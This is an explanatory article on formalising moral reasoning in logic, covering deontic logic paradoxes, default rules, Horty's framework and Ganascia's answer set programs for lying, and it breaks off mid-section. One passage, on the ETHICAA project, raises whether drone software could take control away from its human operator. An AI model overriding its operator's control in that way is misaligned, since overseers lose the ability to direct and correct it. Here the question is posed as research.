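# Modelling moral reasoning in computational logic

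## What does it take to write moral reasoning as logic?

Computational models of moral reasoning state moral principles in a formal language, usually some kind of logic, so that a program can work out which actions the principles allow in a described situation. The models belong to machine ethics, a field that took shape in the early 2000s to study how a machine might take moral considerations into account. They are considered top-down because the programmer writes a moral theory into the program, whereas in a bottom-up approach the program learns from examples.

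In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argue that logic is a practical choice because people can read the rules and a program can show which rules led to its verdict. They add that moral philosophers have always put their theories in declarative form, as statements of what is right. Translating such statements into logic is still harder than it looks, as an old example shows.

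### The murderer at the door

In the 1790s, Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant argued over whether you may lie to a murderer who comes to your door and asks where your friend is, when the friend is hiding in your house. Kant held that you have a duty to be truthful even then. González (2023), in *¿Podemos mentirle al asesino frente a la puerta?*, traces the common charge that Kant's ethics is too rigid to that claim. Constant argued that morality contains many principles and that one should apply whichever best fits the situation. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, moved the case to occupied France, where the Gestapo or the French militia are looking for the friend, and used it to compare three ethical systems on a computer.

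A human reader understands the story at once. A program understands none of it until somebody has written down four things.

Writing moral reasoning as logic first requires facts, such as that the friend is alive, that he is in the house, and that the visitor wants to kill him. Choosing these facts is already a substantial decision. In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier keep only facts whose values change as a result of what the agent (whoever or whatever has to choose) decides. This rule sensibly keeps "the friend is alive" and excludes the colour of the door. But it also excludes "the visitor is a murderer", since nothing the agent says will change that, even though Constant's reply to Kant depends on who is asking.

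The modeller must next list the available decisions. Ganascia's version allows two, telling the truth and telling a lie, because "I" have to answer. Bonnemains and colleagues always count doing nothing as a decision, which in this story would mean keeping silent. If the modeller leaves out an easy option, a situation can look like a hard choice when it isn't one.

The model also needs a link from decisions to outcomes. Ganascia states in a single line that murder is a consequence of telling the truth. Bonnemains and colleagues use two steps, in which a decision leads to an event and the event changes the state of the world. In both cases the modeller asserts the link and the program does not check it. Kant would have objected to this, since in his essay on the case he imagines that the friend has slipped out unnoticed, so that the lie sends the murderer straight to him. Bonnemains and colleagues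 exclude such surprises by assuming that their agent knows every possible decision and all its effects.

Finally, it takes principles to turn all this into a verdict, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Ganascia distinguishes these principles from the causal link. Better science improves the agent's knowledge of consequences, but somebody still has to supply the system of values that ranks murder as worse than lying.

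### Facts, rules and exceptions

In logic programming, the style of programming that most of these authors use, a program consists of facts and rules. A fact is a statement that the program takes as true. A rule has a head and a body, separated by an arrow, and says that the head holds if everything in the body holds:

`dies(friend) ← asks(murderer), tell(truth)`

Under this rule, the friend dies if the murderer asks and you tell the truth. Given the facts `asks(murderer)` and `tell(truth)`, both conditions in the rule's body hold, so the program adds `dies(friend)` to its facts. The program repeats this step, called an inference, with every rule until nothing new follows. A rule with an empty head is a constraint, which forbids the statements in its body from being true together. For example, `← tell(truth), tell(lie)` means that you cannot give both answers.

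Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, is monotonic, meaning that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when you add more. Everyday reasoning is not monotonic. If you are told that Tweety is a bird, you conclude that Tweety flies. When you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, you take that conclusion back, even though Tweety is still a bird.

Classical logic handles exceptions to general rules badly. From "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it follows that Tweety flies. If we add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, it also follows that Tweety does not fly, but the first conclusion remains. The premises now contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. We can rewrite the first premise as "all birds that are not penguins fly", but then we cannot conclude that Tweety flies until we prove that Tweety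 is not a penguin. We would also have to write in and rule out every other exception, such as ostriches, kiwis and birds with broken wings.

A non-monotonic logic is one in which new information can withdraw an earlier conclusion. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2015), in *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents*, compare it to a variable in a computer program that has a default value until some instruction assigns another. For Tweety the rule becomes:

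`flies(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X)`

This is a default rule, which applies unless an exception to it is established. The word "not" stands for negation as failure, which means that the program treats "X is a penguin" as false when it cannot derive it. Logicians use the sign ¬ for the stronger condition that X can be proved not to be a penguin. The difference can matter morally, because `not dangerous(visitor)` holds for every stranger about whom the program knows nothing, while `¬dangerous(visitor)` requires evidence.

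"Do not lie" is much like "birds fly" in that most people accept it and can think of an exception, but nobody can list the exceptions in advance. Ganascia starts from the common view that ethical rules are default rules, and he proposes keeping a general prohibition on lying while letting a justified exception override it in a particular case. He does this in answer set programming, where the programmer writes rules and a solver returns every consistent set of conclusions they support.

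The proposal conflicts with some moral theories. Kant held that the rule against lying has no such exceptions, and particularists, who deny that moral judgement depends on general principles, would object to starting from rules at all. The person writing the program must also decide what should count as an exception, because a default rule only determines what follows once an exception is established.

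### Moral theories and the two trolley cases

The principles in these models come from a handful of moral theories. Consequentialism holds that the right option is the one with the best consequences. This is harder to program than it sounds, because Boissier and colleagues cite a count of eleven separate claims that each specify part of what "best consequences" means, and the programmer has to choose among them before writing any code. Deontological ethics holds that a decision is right or wrong according to the duties and prohibitions that apply to it, whatever its consequences. In Boissier and colleagues' example, the consequentialist says one should not lie because lying is bad, while the deontologist says one should not lie because lying is forbidden.

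The philosopher W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, thought that no single principle was enough. He listed several prima facie duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done and not injuring others. Each holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the particular case, and Ross gave no fixed ranking that would settle every conflict. A follower of Ross can say that, at the door, the duty to be truthful is real but the duty to protect the friend outweighs it.

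Under the doctrine of double effect, an act with both a good and a bad effect may be permissible if it is not itself bad, if the agent intends the harm neither as an end nor as a means to the good, and if the harm is proportionate to the good. The doctrine mixes the other two approaches, since one condition concerns the nature of the act and another concerns the balance of outcomes. Unlike either of them, it also requires distinguishing a means from a side effect, so a program must represent how the outcome came about.

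The theories also need different material. *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), a white paper from the French research project ETHICAA, points out that a consequentialist model needs a theory of the good to define what it should maximise. A rule such as "never lie" needs no such theory. Virtue ethics, which bases right action on what a person of good character would do, rarely appears in this literature. Bonnemains and colleagues leave it out because they consider virtues complex human properties that can hardly be attributed to a machine.

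Nearly everyone uses two stories from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson as test cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people working on the track unless you move a switch to divert it to another track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five people, but you are standing on a bridge between it and them, beside a fat man heavy enough to stop it. If you push him onto the track, he dies and the five live.

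The same number of people live and die in both cases, and Bonnemains and colleagues also stipulate that all human lives are equal, so a theory based only on who lives and who dies cannot distinguish the two. Many people do distinguish them, and so does the doctrine of double effect, because on the footbridge the man's death is what saves the five. The pair is therefore useful to a modeller, since a formal model that gives the same verdict on both ignores how the harm comes about. The stories are poor guides to anything else because their outcomes are certain and they offer only two options.

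### Dilemmas and contradictions

Bonnemains and colleagues define a moral dilemma as a situation in which every available decision overrides at least one moral principle. They warn that this is the usual sense of the term, "not the logic one".

A logical contradiction consists of a statement and its negation, both asserted. For someone facing the murderer, "if I lie, I break the rule against lying" and "if I tell the truth, I help to kill my friend" are both true and consistent with each other. A contradiction arises only when the duties are written down in particular ways. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, uses O(p) to mean "p ought to be the case". Two conflicting duties then become O(p) and O(q), where p and q cannot both be true, and under the usual axioms that pair is inconsistent. According to Boissier and colleagues, some seventy years of debate about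 dilemmas have mainly concerned how to deal with this inconsistency. Some philosophers take it as evidence that real dilemmas do not exist, and that an apparent one shows either a missing priority between duties or a fault in the theory. Others hold that dilemmas are real and that the axioms must be changed.

A program could notice a dilemma by applying the definition in the ETHICAA white paper, which calls a situation a dilemma when no available decision is satisfactory. A decision is unsatisfactory if the agent regards the decision itself, or at least one of its consequences, as negative. Taken literally, this definition is very broad and would include a choice between two medicines that each have a mild side effect. It makes more sense as an alarm, and the white paper proposes that a robot could use it to call its operator. The alarm depends on what the robot perceives, though, so a robot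 that misses a bad consequence would also miss the dilemma.

### What the models are for, and who makes them

Researchers write moral principles as logic for different reasons, and some do it to clarify a moral theory. Ganascia separates his "computational model of ethics" from the ethics of artificial agents, and says that he wants to understand the logic on which classical ethical systems rely. Programming a theory exposes its hidden assumptions. He found, for instance, that Kant's argument treats a statement as a public act, while Constant's treats it as something passing between a speaker and a particular hearer. A companion article, Ganascia's *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, describes the aim as computing the logical consequences of different ethical theories.

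Others want to build an agent that acts on moral principles, such as a car or a care robot. A third group, which mainly describes Bonnemains and colleagues, wants to advise a human operator. Their model is part of a planned manager that would share authority between a robot and a human, and they want the machine to be able to explain a judgement to the person working with it.

These aims set different standards of success. A program that faithfully reproduces Kant's answer to the murderer can clarify his theory well, but it should not be used to make real decisions. An adviser can usefully report that two theories disagree without choosing between them, whereas an agent facing an approaching trolley has to choose what to do. Much of the criticism of these models seems to come from judging work done for one purpose by the standard of another.

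Outside France, Thomas Powers examined whether deontic and default logics could express Kant's test for moral rules, and Selmer Bringsjord's group used a theorem prover to compare ethical codes for hospital robots. Luís Moniz Pereira and his co-authors modelled double effect in logic programs. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson built systems that learn from cases which of several prima facie duties should prevail, and Marek Sergot worked on conditional commands that admit exceptions. Dyoub and colleagues survey all this work and conclude that no solution so far is fully convincing.

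In Paris, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's group at the computer science laboratory LIP6 moved from studying lying to studying causation and responsibility. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, was the main result. Vincent Bonnemains, Claire Saurel and Catherine Tessier worked at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre.

The two groups met in ETHICAA ("Ethics and Autonomous Agents"), a project that the French National Research Agency (ANR) funded with 993,788 euros from January 2014. Grégory Bonnet of the University of Caen coordinated it. The rest of the six partners were Olivier Boissier's team in Saint-Étienne, the Institut Mines-Télécom and Ardans, a knowledge-engineering company. ANR's *ETHICs and Autonomous Agents* lists a planned length of 48 months, while ETHICAA's *French National Research Agency Funding* lists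 55, which fits better with a white paper dated July 2018.

The project aimed to define an autonomous entity that could manage ethical conflicts. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) identifies such conflicts within one agent, between an agent and the principles of the system it belongs to, between an agent and a human operator or user, and among several agents. In one case, a drone must crash either on an outpost where its operator's relatives are or on a small village. The operator may have personal reasons that the drone's software has no information about, and Belloni, Berger and colleagues ask whether the software could ever take control away from him.

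In *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents*, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2014) planned to score the result partly by the share of known conflicts it detected, which requires someone to have identified the conflicts beforehand. Human experts would judge the quality of its explanations subjectively. By 2018 the partners had tried their models on trolley dilemmas and then on more realistic material such as high-frequency auctions. In their white paper, they also insist that a "value" coded in a machine is a drastic simplification of what philosophers mean by the word, and that the machine will never be "moral".

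## Why do conflicting duties break standard deontic logic?

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright launched modern deontic logic in 1951 with a system modelled on the logic of necessity, which logicians already knew how to handle. "Obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" relate to one another much as "necessary", "possible" and "impossible" do. Ernst Mally had made an earlier attempt in 1926, but in his system whatever ought to be the case is the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, he reluctantly accepted this result.

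Von Wright applied his operators to acts. Later logicians applied them to statements and adjusted the rules, which produced standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes it as the most cited and studied system in the field. Two conflicting duties produce a contradiction in this system.

### The axioms

Standard deontic logic adds the operator O to ordinary logic, where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and → means "if ... then". Something is forbidden when its negation is obligatory, O(¬p), and permitted when its negation is not obligatory, ¬O(¬p). Three principles govern the operator:

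- **K:** `O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q))`. If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case.
- **D:** `O(p) → ¬O(¬p)`. Nothing obligatory is also forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if logic alone proves p, then O(p) holds.

Necessitation is strange as a moral principle, since it makes "it rains or it does not rain" obligatory. Logicians accept it mostly because it places the system in a well-understood family of logics.

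Standard deontic logic is usually interpreted using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A world is acceptable if everything that ought to be the case is the case in it. O(p) is true when p holds in every acceptable world. Axiom D then amounts to assuming that at least one world is acceptable.

Two further rules follow from the axioms. The rule of inheritance is that if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q). This follows by applying necessitation to `p → q` and then using K. The rule of agglomeration is that O(p) and O(q) together imply O(p ∧ q). This follows by applying necessitation to the logical truth `p → (q → (p ∧ q))` and then using K twice to distribute O over the implications. Agglomeration seems harmless, because if you ought to feed the cat and ought to lock the door, then surely you ought to do both.

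### Two promises and a contradiction

Suppose you have promised Jones that you will meet him now, and promised Smith that you will not meet Jones now. Let j stand for "you meet Jones".

1. `O(j)`, because of your promise to Jones.
2. `O(¬j)`, because of your promise to Smith.
3. `O(j ∧ ¬j)`, from lines 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
4. `O(¬(j ∧ ¬j))`, by necessitation, since logic proves that you cannot both meet him and not meet him.
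5. `¬O(j ∧ ¬j)`, from line 4 by axiom D.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. A shorter proof uses D to turn line 1 directly into ¬O(¬j), which contradicts line 2. Deleting D would not be enough to allow for moral dilemmas, because lines 1 to 3 do not use it, and line 3 still makes every statement obligatory. A contradiction logically implies every statement, so by inheritance `O(j ∧ ¬j)` implies O(q) for any q. If q is "you burn down Smith's house", then you ought to burn down Smith's house, and you also ought not to, because the same argument works for ¬q.

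When two promises conflict, there is no world in which you keep both, so no world is acceptable. Any statement is then trivially true "in every acceptable world", which makes everything obligatory, a result logicians call deontic explosion.

Few real conflicts are as direct as this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's other example is Plato's dilemma, in which you have agreed to meet someone for lunch and must also rush your choking child to hospital. Writing l for the lunch and h for the hospital gives O(l) and O(h), and these are perfectly consistent in standard deontic logic. If the restaurant were inside the hospital you might manage both. The contradiction appears only when we add two more premises, using ◇ for "it is possible that":

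1. `O(l)` and `O(h)`, the two duties.
2. `¬◇(l ∧ h)`, because you cannot do both.
3. `O(p) → ◇p`, the principle that "ought" implies "can".
4. `O(l ∧ h)`, from line 1 by agglomeration.
5. `◇(l ∧ h)`, from lines 3 and 4, which contradicts line 2.

The murderer at the door is a conflict of this practical kind. Telling the truth and keeping your friend alive are logically compatible, but the murderer's plans prevent you from doing both. We could avoid the problem by denying that "ought" implies "can", but then we would have to accept that you can have a duty to be in two places at once.

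Nearly everyone agrees about what to do in Plato's dilemma, which suggests a defence of the axioms. In Ross's terms, the lunch is a prima facie duty and the hospital is your duty all things considered. If O represents only duties all things considered, then O(l) was never true and there is no conflict to represent. This defence is consistent, but it makes standard deontic logic much less useful. The logic cannot represent one duty outweighing another, so somebody would have to weigh the duties first and then enter the answer. The defence also works only if one duty always outweighs the other, which is doubtful for two equally serious promises.

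### What Jones ought to do after breaking a duty

Standard deontic logic can produce a contradiction even when nobody's duties conflict. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, of whom four things are true:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

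These sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies when somebody has violated another duty. Such duties are common. For example, people who hurt a friend should apologise, and people who return library books late should pay the fine. Ross's duty to repair the wrongs one has done also has this form, so any serious model of moral reasoning must be able to express such duties.

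Let g be "Jones goes" and t be "Jones tells them he is coming". The first and last sentences are simply O(g) and ¬g. The two conditionals in the middle cause the problem, because O can apply either to the whole conditional or only to its second half.

| Where O goes | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the English | `O(g → t)` | `¬g → O(¬t)` | Contradiction |
| Around both conditionals | `O(g → t)` | `O(¬g → ¬t)` | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
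| Inside both conditionals | `g → O(t)` | `¬g → O(¬t)` | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

If we formalise the sentences as they are worded in English, `O(g)` and `O(g → t)` give `O(t)` by axiom K, while `¬g` and `¬g → O(¬t)` give `O(¬t)` by ordinary logic. Axiom D rules out having both. But Jones doesn't have two conflicting duties, so the conflict comes from how we formalised the sentences.

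Placing O around both conditionals avoids the contradiction but makes the third sentence redundant. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if he does not go, he does not tell them" is true in every world in which Jones goes. O(g) therefore already implies `O(¬g → ¬t)`. It also implies `O(¬g → t)`, the obligation that if Jones does not go, he tells them he is coming. If O is placed inside both conditionals instead, the second sentence follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, for the same reason.

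The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a version in which you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you ought to apologise on Saturday if you fail. It points out that deleting D does not solve this puzzle either, because the unwanted pair of duties remains and explosion follows. Agglomeration also produces an odd result. You ought to keep the promise and, since you break it, you ought to apologise, so you ought to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

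Almost all deontic logicians now agree with Chisholm that we cannot build a conditional duty out of O and the ordinary "if". They write it as O(q|p), "if p, then q ought to be the case". They still disagree about when a conditional duty implies an unconditional one. Under factual detachment, p and O(q|p) imply O(q), so the fact that Jones stays at home gives him a duty not to call. Under deontic detachment, O(p) and O(q|p) imply O(q), so his duty to go gives him a duty to call. If we accept both rules without restriction, Jones again ought to call and ought not to.

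### Giving up agglomeration

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1973 that logicians should stop assuming that moral dilemmas are impossible. He wrote that the problem of conflict "reveals serious flaws in the philosophical and semantic foundations" of orthodox deontic logic. The step from line 2 to line 3 in the Jones and Smith proof is an obvious one to question, because you made separate promises to Jones and Smith but never promised anybody to both meet Jones and not meet him.

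We can block that step by giving each source of duty its own set of acceptable worlds and counting p as obligatory if it holds in every world of at least one set. You meet Jones in every world that fits your promise to him and in none that fit your promise to Smith, so O(j) and O(¬j) are both true. O(j ∧ ¬j) is false because no set contains a world in which you both meet Jones and do not meet him, so there is no explosion.

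Giving up agglomeration, the rule for combining duties, also blocks inferences we want. Suppose that, besides the two promises, you ought to visit Tom, and it ought to be that if you visit Tom you give him a letter from Jane. Plainly you ought to give Tom the letter, and nothing about Jones or Smith affects this. But we can't derive it without combining the two duties about Tom. We also have to give up K, because K and agglomeration are equivalent in the presence of inheritance.

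A natural compromise is to combine duties only when they are consistent with each other. This would restore the duty to give Tom the letter, but it would also indirectly bring back explosion. Let r be "you rob Smith".

1. `O(j)` implies `O(j ∨ r)` by inheritance, since meeting Jones logically implies meeting Jones or robbing Smith.
2. `j ∨ r` is consistent with `¬j`, so the compromise allows us to combine them into `O((j ∨ r) ∧ ¬j)`.
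3. If you meet Jones or rob Smith, and you do not meet Jones, then you rob Smith. So `O(r)` follows by inheritance.

Inheritance is one possible source of the problem. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross) had already objected in 1941 that it turns a duty to post a letter into a duty to post it or burn it. Some logicians drop or weaken inheritance, and others change the meaning of negation so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each of these strategies still fails to yield the conclusion about Tom's letter.

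A better response is to combine only your original duties, not logical consequences of them such as "meet Jones or rob Smith". Van Fraassen's sketch pointed in this direction by starting from the imperatives a person is under and working out the obligations from those. We first collect your original duties into groups that are as large as possible without becoming inconsistent, then draw conclusions from each group. This gives one group with the promise to Jones and one with the promise to Smith. Both include the duties about Tom, so both yield the letter, and neither yields the robbery.

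### Ranking situations from better to worse

Dyadic deontic logic was designed for conditional duties. Its name comes from its operator O(q|p), which takes two statements. Bengt Hansson's 1969 version ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and O(q|p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional duty holds in all the best worlds overall.

Jones's situation now has a simple model with four worlds, listed here from best to worst:

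1. He goes and tells his neighbours he is coming.
2. He stays at home and says nothing.
3. He goes without telling them.
4. He tells them he is coming and stays at home.

In the best world Jones goes, so he ought to go. The best world in which he goes is one where he tells them, and the best world in which he stays at home is one where he says nothing, so both conditional duties are true. Adding that Jones actually stays at home creates no contradiction. None of the four sentences is redundant, because a different ranking of the worlds could make one of the duties false and leave the others true.

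But suppose Jones is at home, does not intend to go, and wants to know whether to call his neighbours. Under the ranking, he still ought to go and to call them, because he does both in the best world. The duty not to call remains conditional, and his staying at home does not make it an actual duty. Supporters of the approach usually add a restricted version of factual detachment, which applies only when the condition is settled. Jones then ought not to call if the last train has left, but if he could still go and simply doesn't want to, he ought to call and go.

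One could argue that restricting factual detachment is right, even though it makes the program's job harder. James Forrester's 1984 example supports the restriction. If a man is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. With unrestricted factual detachment, his decision to kill her would give him a duty to kill her gently, although he could still decide not to kill her at all.

In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead separated ideal duties from actual ones. In their system, you ideally ought to keep the promise to your friend and not apologise, but once you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. You cannot act on both duties, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which should guide you. It also objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here.

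A single ranking also doesn't solve the original problem. If O(j|p) and O(¬j|p) were both true, you would both meet and not meet Jones in the best p-worlds, which is impossible. The dyadic approach explains well what to do after breaking a duty, but it still rules out two conflicting duties under the same condition.

### Duties as default rules

John Horty proposed borrowing from research on exceptions to general rules. His *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic* (1994) built on van Fraassen's article and argued that non-monotonic logic might suit moral dilemmas better than the ordinary logic of O. He also hoped it would bring the subject closer to the problems of real agents, since some non-monotonic logics had been tried out in realistic situations.

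He started from Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) describes a Reiter default as having a prerequisite, one or more justifications, and a consequent. If the prerequisite is true and the justifications are consistent with what we believe so far, we may add the consequent. The set of conclusions we have after applying all the rules we can is called an extension. Applying the rules in a different order can produce a different extension. Logicians often use the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans by default are not, we conclude in one extension that Nixon was a pacifist and in another that he was not.

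Nixon's two extensions look a lot like your two promises. In Horty's framework, a duty is the conclusion of a default rule and the reason for the duty is the rule's premise. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) gives a compact definition. A default theory consists of a set W of facts, a set D of default rules of the form `X → Y`, and a priority order <, where `δ < δ′` means that rule δ′ has priority over rule δ. The arrow here marks a default, so it allows exceptions. A scenario S is any selection of rules from D, and we test a scenario by asking three questions about each rule:

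- Is the rule triggered? It is if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- Is it conflicted? It is if those same facts and conclusions imply the negation of its conclusion.
- Is it defeated? It is if some triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out this rule's conclusion.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. The conclusions of a proper scenario, together with the facts, form an extension.

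Take the choking child. The facts are that you promised to come to lunch, that your child is choking, and that you cannot both go to lunch and go to the hospital. The rules are:

`δ1: promised → lunch`
`δ2: choking → hospital`

with `δ1 < δ2`. The scenario {δ1} is not proper, because δ2 is triggered, has priority and rules out lunch, so it defeats δ1. The scenario {δ1, δ2} is not proper either, because its conclusions contradict the facts. That leaves {δ2}, in which δ2 is binding and δ1 is not. You ought to go to the hospital. The promise is still in the theory as a reason, and if we delete the fact that your child is choking, the duty to go to lunch comes back.

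Defaults can also concern the facts on which a duty depends. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), Mary is an adult, adults are employed unless they are university students, and employed people ought to fill in an annual tax form. We conclude that Mary ought to fill in the form. If we then learn that she is a student, we can no longer conclude by default that she is employed, or therefore that she ought to fill in the form. We conclude instead that she ought to pay tuition fees.

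### Both duties, or one or the other?

If neither rule has priority, there can be two proper scenarios. Suppose you have promised to have lunch with Ann and, at the same hour in another town, with Bob. The scenario containing only the promise to Ann is proper, because the promise to Bob is triggered but conflicted. By the same reasoning, the scenario containing only the promise to Bob is also proper. The two scenarios give two extensions, and we have to decide what you ought to do when the extensions differ.

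On one reading, you ought to do anything that at least one extension contains. So you ought to have lunch with Ann and you ought to have lunch with Bob, but you have no duty to do both, because no single extension contains both lunches. Agglomeration fails across extensions, as van Fraassen wanted, but it still works within each one, so Tom gets his letter.

On the other reading, you ought to do only what every extension contains. Neither lunch is in both extensions, but "lunch with Ann or lunch with Bob" is, since each lunch implies it. So you have a single duty to keep one promise or the other. This reading restores both agglomeration and axiom D, because whatever is in every consistent extension is consistent. *Moral conflict and its structure* (Brink, 1994) defends the same view on philosophical grounds. Brink accepts that some conflicts have no solution, but holds that the only all-things-considered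 obligation in such a case is to satisfy one or the other of the conflicting prima facie obligations.

The one-or-the-other reading is more convenient for someone who has to act, because it never requires the impossible. It is less convincing as a description of what you owe. If you have lunch with Ann, Bob has a complaint, which is hard to explain if your only duty was to have lunch with one of them. In the case of Jones and Smith, this reading gives you a duty to meet Jones or not meet him, which you will fulfil whatever you do. The reading on which both duties stand explains Bob's complaint, and perhaps also the regret people feel after choosing, but you cannot fulfil both duties. A modeller can use the single duty to choose an action and the two separate duties to record what the action left undone.

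Horty later developed the framework into a general theory of reasons. According to the review of *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory is meant to explain where reasons come from and how they lead to conclusions. Ganascia's programs about lying use closely related rules with exceptions, with answer sets in the role of extensions.

The default approach also has drawbacks. If we give it Chisholm's puzzle and include "Jones does not go" among the facts, the rule that he should go conflicts with the facts and drops out, and the rule that he should not call becomes binding. This is sensible advice if Jones is staying at home, but the theory no longer contains a duty that he has broken. A program that also has to report violations would need to work out his duties again without the fact that he does not go. The larger drawback is that somebody has to supply the priorities.

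### The motorway and the black ice

Sometimes the rules themselves settle which has priority. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, give an example that they credit to Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. A car on a motorway has to go at least 80 km/h, but on black ice it has to go at most 30. As default rules:

`δ1: motorway → speed at least 80`
`δ2: motorway ∧ ice → speed at most 30`

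On a dry motorway only δ1 is triggered, and the driver ought to do at least 80. On an icy one both rules are triggered, and no speed satisfies both. Without a priority there would be two proper scenarios, one of which would have the driver do at least 80 on ice. But whenever the premise of δ2 is true, so is the premise of δ1, but not vice versa. The rule about ice is therefore more specific, and the principle of specificity gives it priority. So `δ1 < δ2`, the scenario {δ2} is the only proper one, and the driver slows down. By the same reasoning, we conclude that a penguin does not fly even though it is a bird.

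We could also represent the motorway by ranking worlds, which would give the right speeds but also imply that there ought to be no ice on the motorway. In all the best motorway worlds, the car does at least 80. If one of them had ice, it would also be one of the best icy motorway worlds, where the car does at most 30. The car can't do both, so none of the best motorway worlds has ice. A plain ranking therefore treats ice as a violation, like Jones staying at home, rather than as a circumstance in which a different rule applies. Logicians are still working on combining rankings with exceptions, most recently in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026).

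Specificity works in the motorway example because whoever wrote the rule about ice meant it as an exception to the general rule. Suppose the car also carries a passenger who is bleeding badly, and we add a rule that a driver on a motorway with such a passenger should do at least 80. One rule applies to motorways with ice and the other to motorways with a bleeding passenger. Neither condition includes the other, so specificity gives neither rule priority and there are again two proper scenarios. We could write a third, more specific rule for icy motorways with bleeding passengers, but we would already have to know what the driver should do in order to write it.

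The promises to Ann and Bob are harder still, because both duties come from the same rule, "if you promised, keep the promise", applied to two people. Comparing the premises therefore can't give either duty priority. The priority would have to come from something else, such as how much each lunch matters to the person waiting. Horty's framework allows for this. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes his fixed priority theories, in which the modeller sets the order in advance, from variable priority theories, in which further reasons determine the order in each context. Those further reasons are also default rules that somebody has to write, and a particularist would doubt that anyone can write them.

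Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that ordering norms is an efficient way to deal with conflicts between them but cannot solve dilemmas. This makes sense given their definition of a dilemma as a situation with no satisfying decision. A priority can select a decision, such as taking your child to the hospital, but that decision still overrides a duty. By contrast, nobody thinks that a driver doing 30 on the icy motorway has failed in a duty to do 80.

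## How did Ganascia use rules with exceptions to model lying?

Like Horty, Ganascia treated moral rules as defaults, but he also wanted to run them as programs. In 2007 he wrote programs for three ethical systems, which he attributed to Aristotle, Kant and Constant, and tried each on the murderer at the door. He chose answer set programming partly because it had efficient solvers. It can express almost all of the non-monotonic logics that logicians proposed around 1980, including Reiter's default logic, whereas most of the software for those logics was very inefficient, according to Ganascia.

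### What an answer set is

A rule in answer set programming has this general form:

`L0 or … or Lk ← Lk+1, …, Lm, not Lm+1, …, not Ln`

Each L is a literal, either a simple statement such as `lie` or its negation, `¬lie`. The rule means that if all the plain literals in the body hold, and the program cannot derive any of the literals marked "not", then at least one literal in the head holds. Most of Ganascia's rules have only one literal in the head.

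Here is a program of three lines:

`asked`
`truth ← asked, not lie`
`lie ← asked, not truth`

Somebody has asked you a question. You tell the truth unless you lie, and you lie unless you tell the truth. To find the answer sets, we guess a set of literals and check whether the program supports exactly that set. If we guess {asked, truth}, we delete the third line, because it applies only if the program cannot derive `truth`, which contradicts our guess. The second line applies only if the program cannot derive `lie`, which agrees with our guess, so we shorten it to `truth ← asked`. The remaining lines let us derive `asked` and `truth`, exactly as we guessed, so {asked, truth} is an answer set. By the same reasoning, so is {asked, lie}.

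The other guesses fail. If we guess {asked}, both rules stay and we also derive `truth` and `lie`, which are not in the guess. If we guess all three literals, we delete both rules and can derive only `asked`.

Ganascia describes an answer set as a minimal set of literals that satisfies every rule. All answer sets fit this description, but so do some other sets. For example, {lie} and {truth} are both minimal sets that satisfy the single rule `lie ← not truth`, but only {lie} is an answer set, because no rule gives us a reason to believe `truth`.

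If we add the constraint `← lie` to the three lines, only the answer set with `truth` remains. Adding `¬lie` as a fact also leaves only the truth, since no answer set may contain both a literal and its negation. We can't add `not lie` as a fact, because it only states a condition about what the program fails to derive. Some programs, such as `lie ← not lie`, have no answer set. If we assume that you lie, the rule no longer applies and no other rule derives `lie`. If we assume that you don't, the rule derives that you do.

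### Aristotle and the least bad act

In the first program, you compare the available acts and choose the least unjust one. With some conditions about persons and goals left out, the rules for choosing are:

`act(A) ← answers(A), not unjust(A)`
`← act(A), act(B), A ≠ B`
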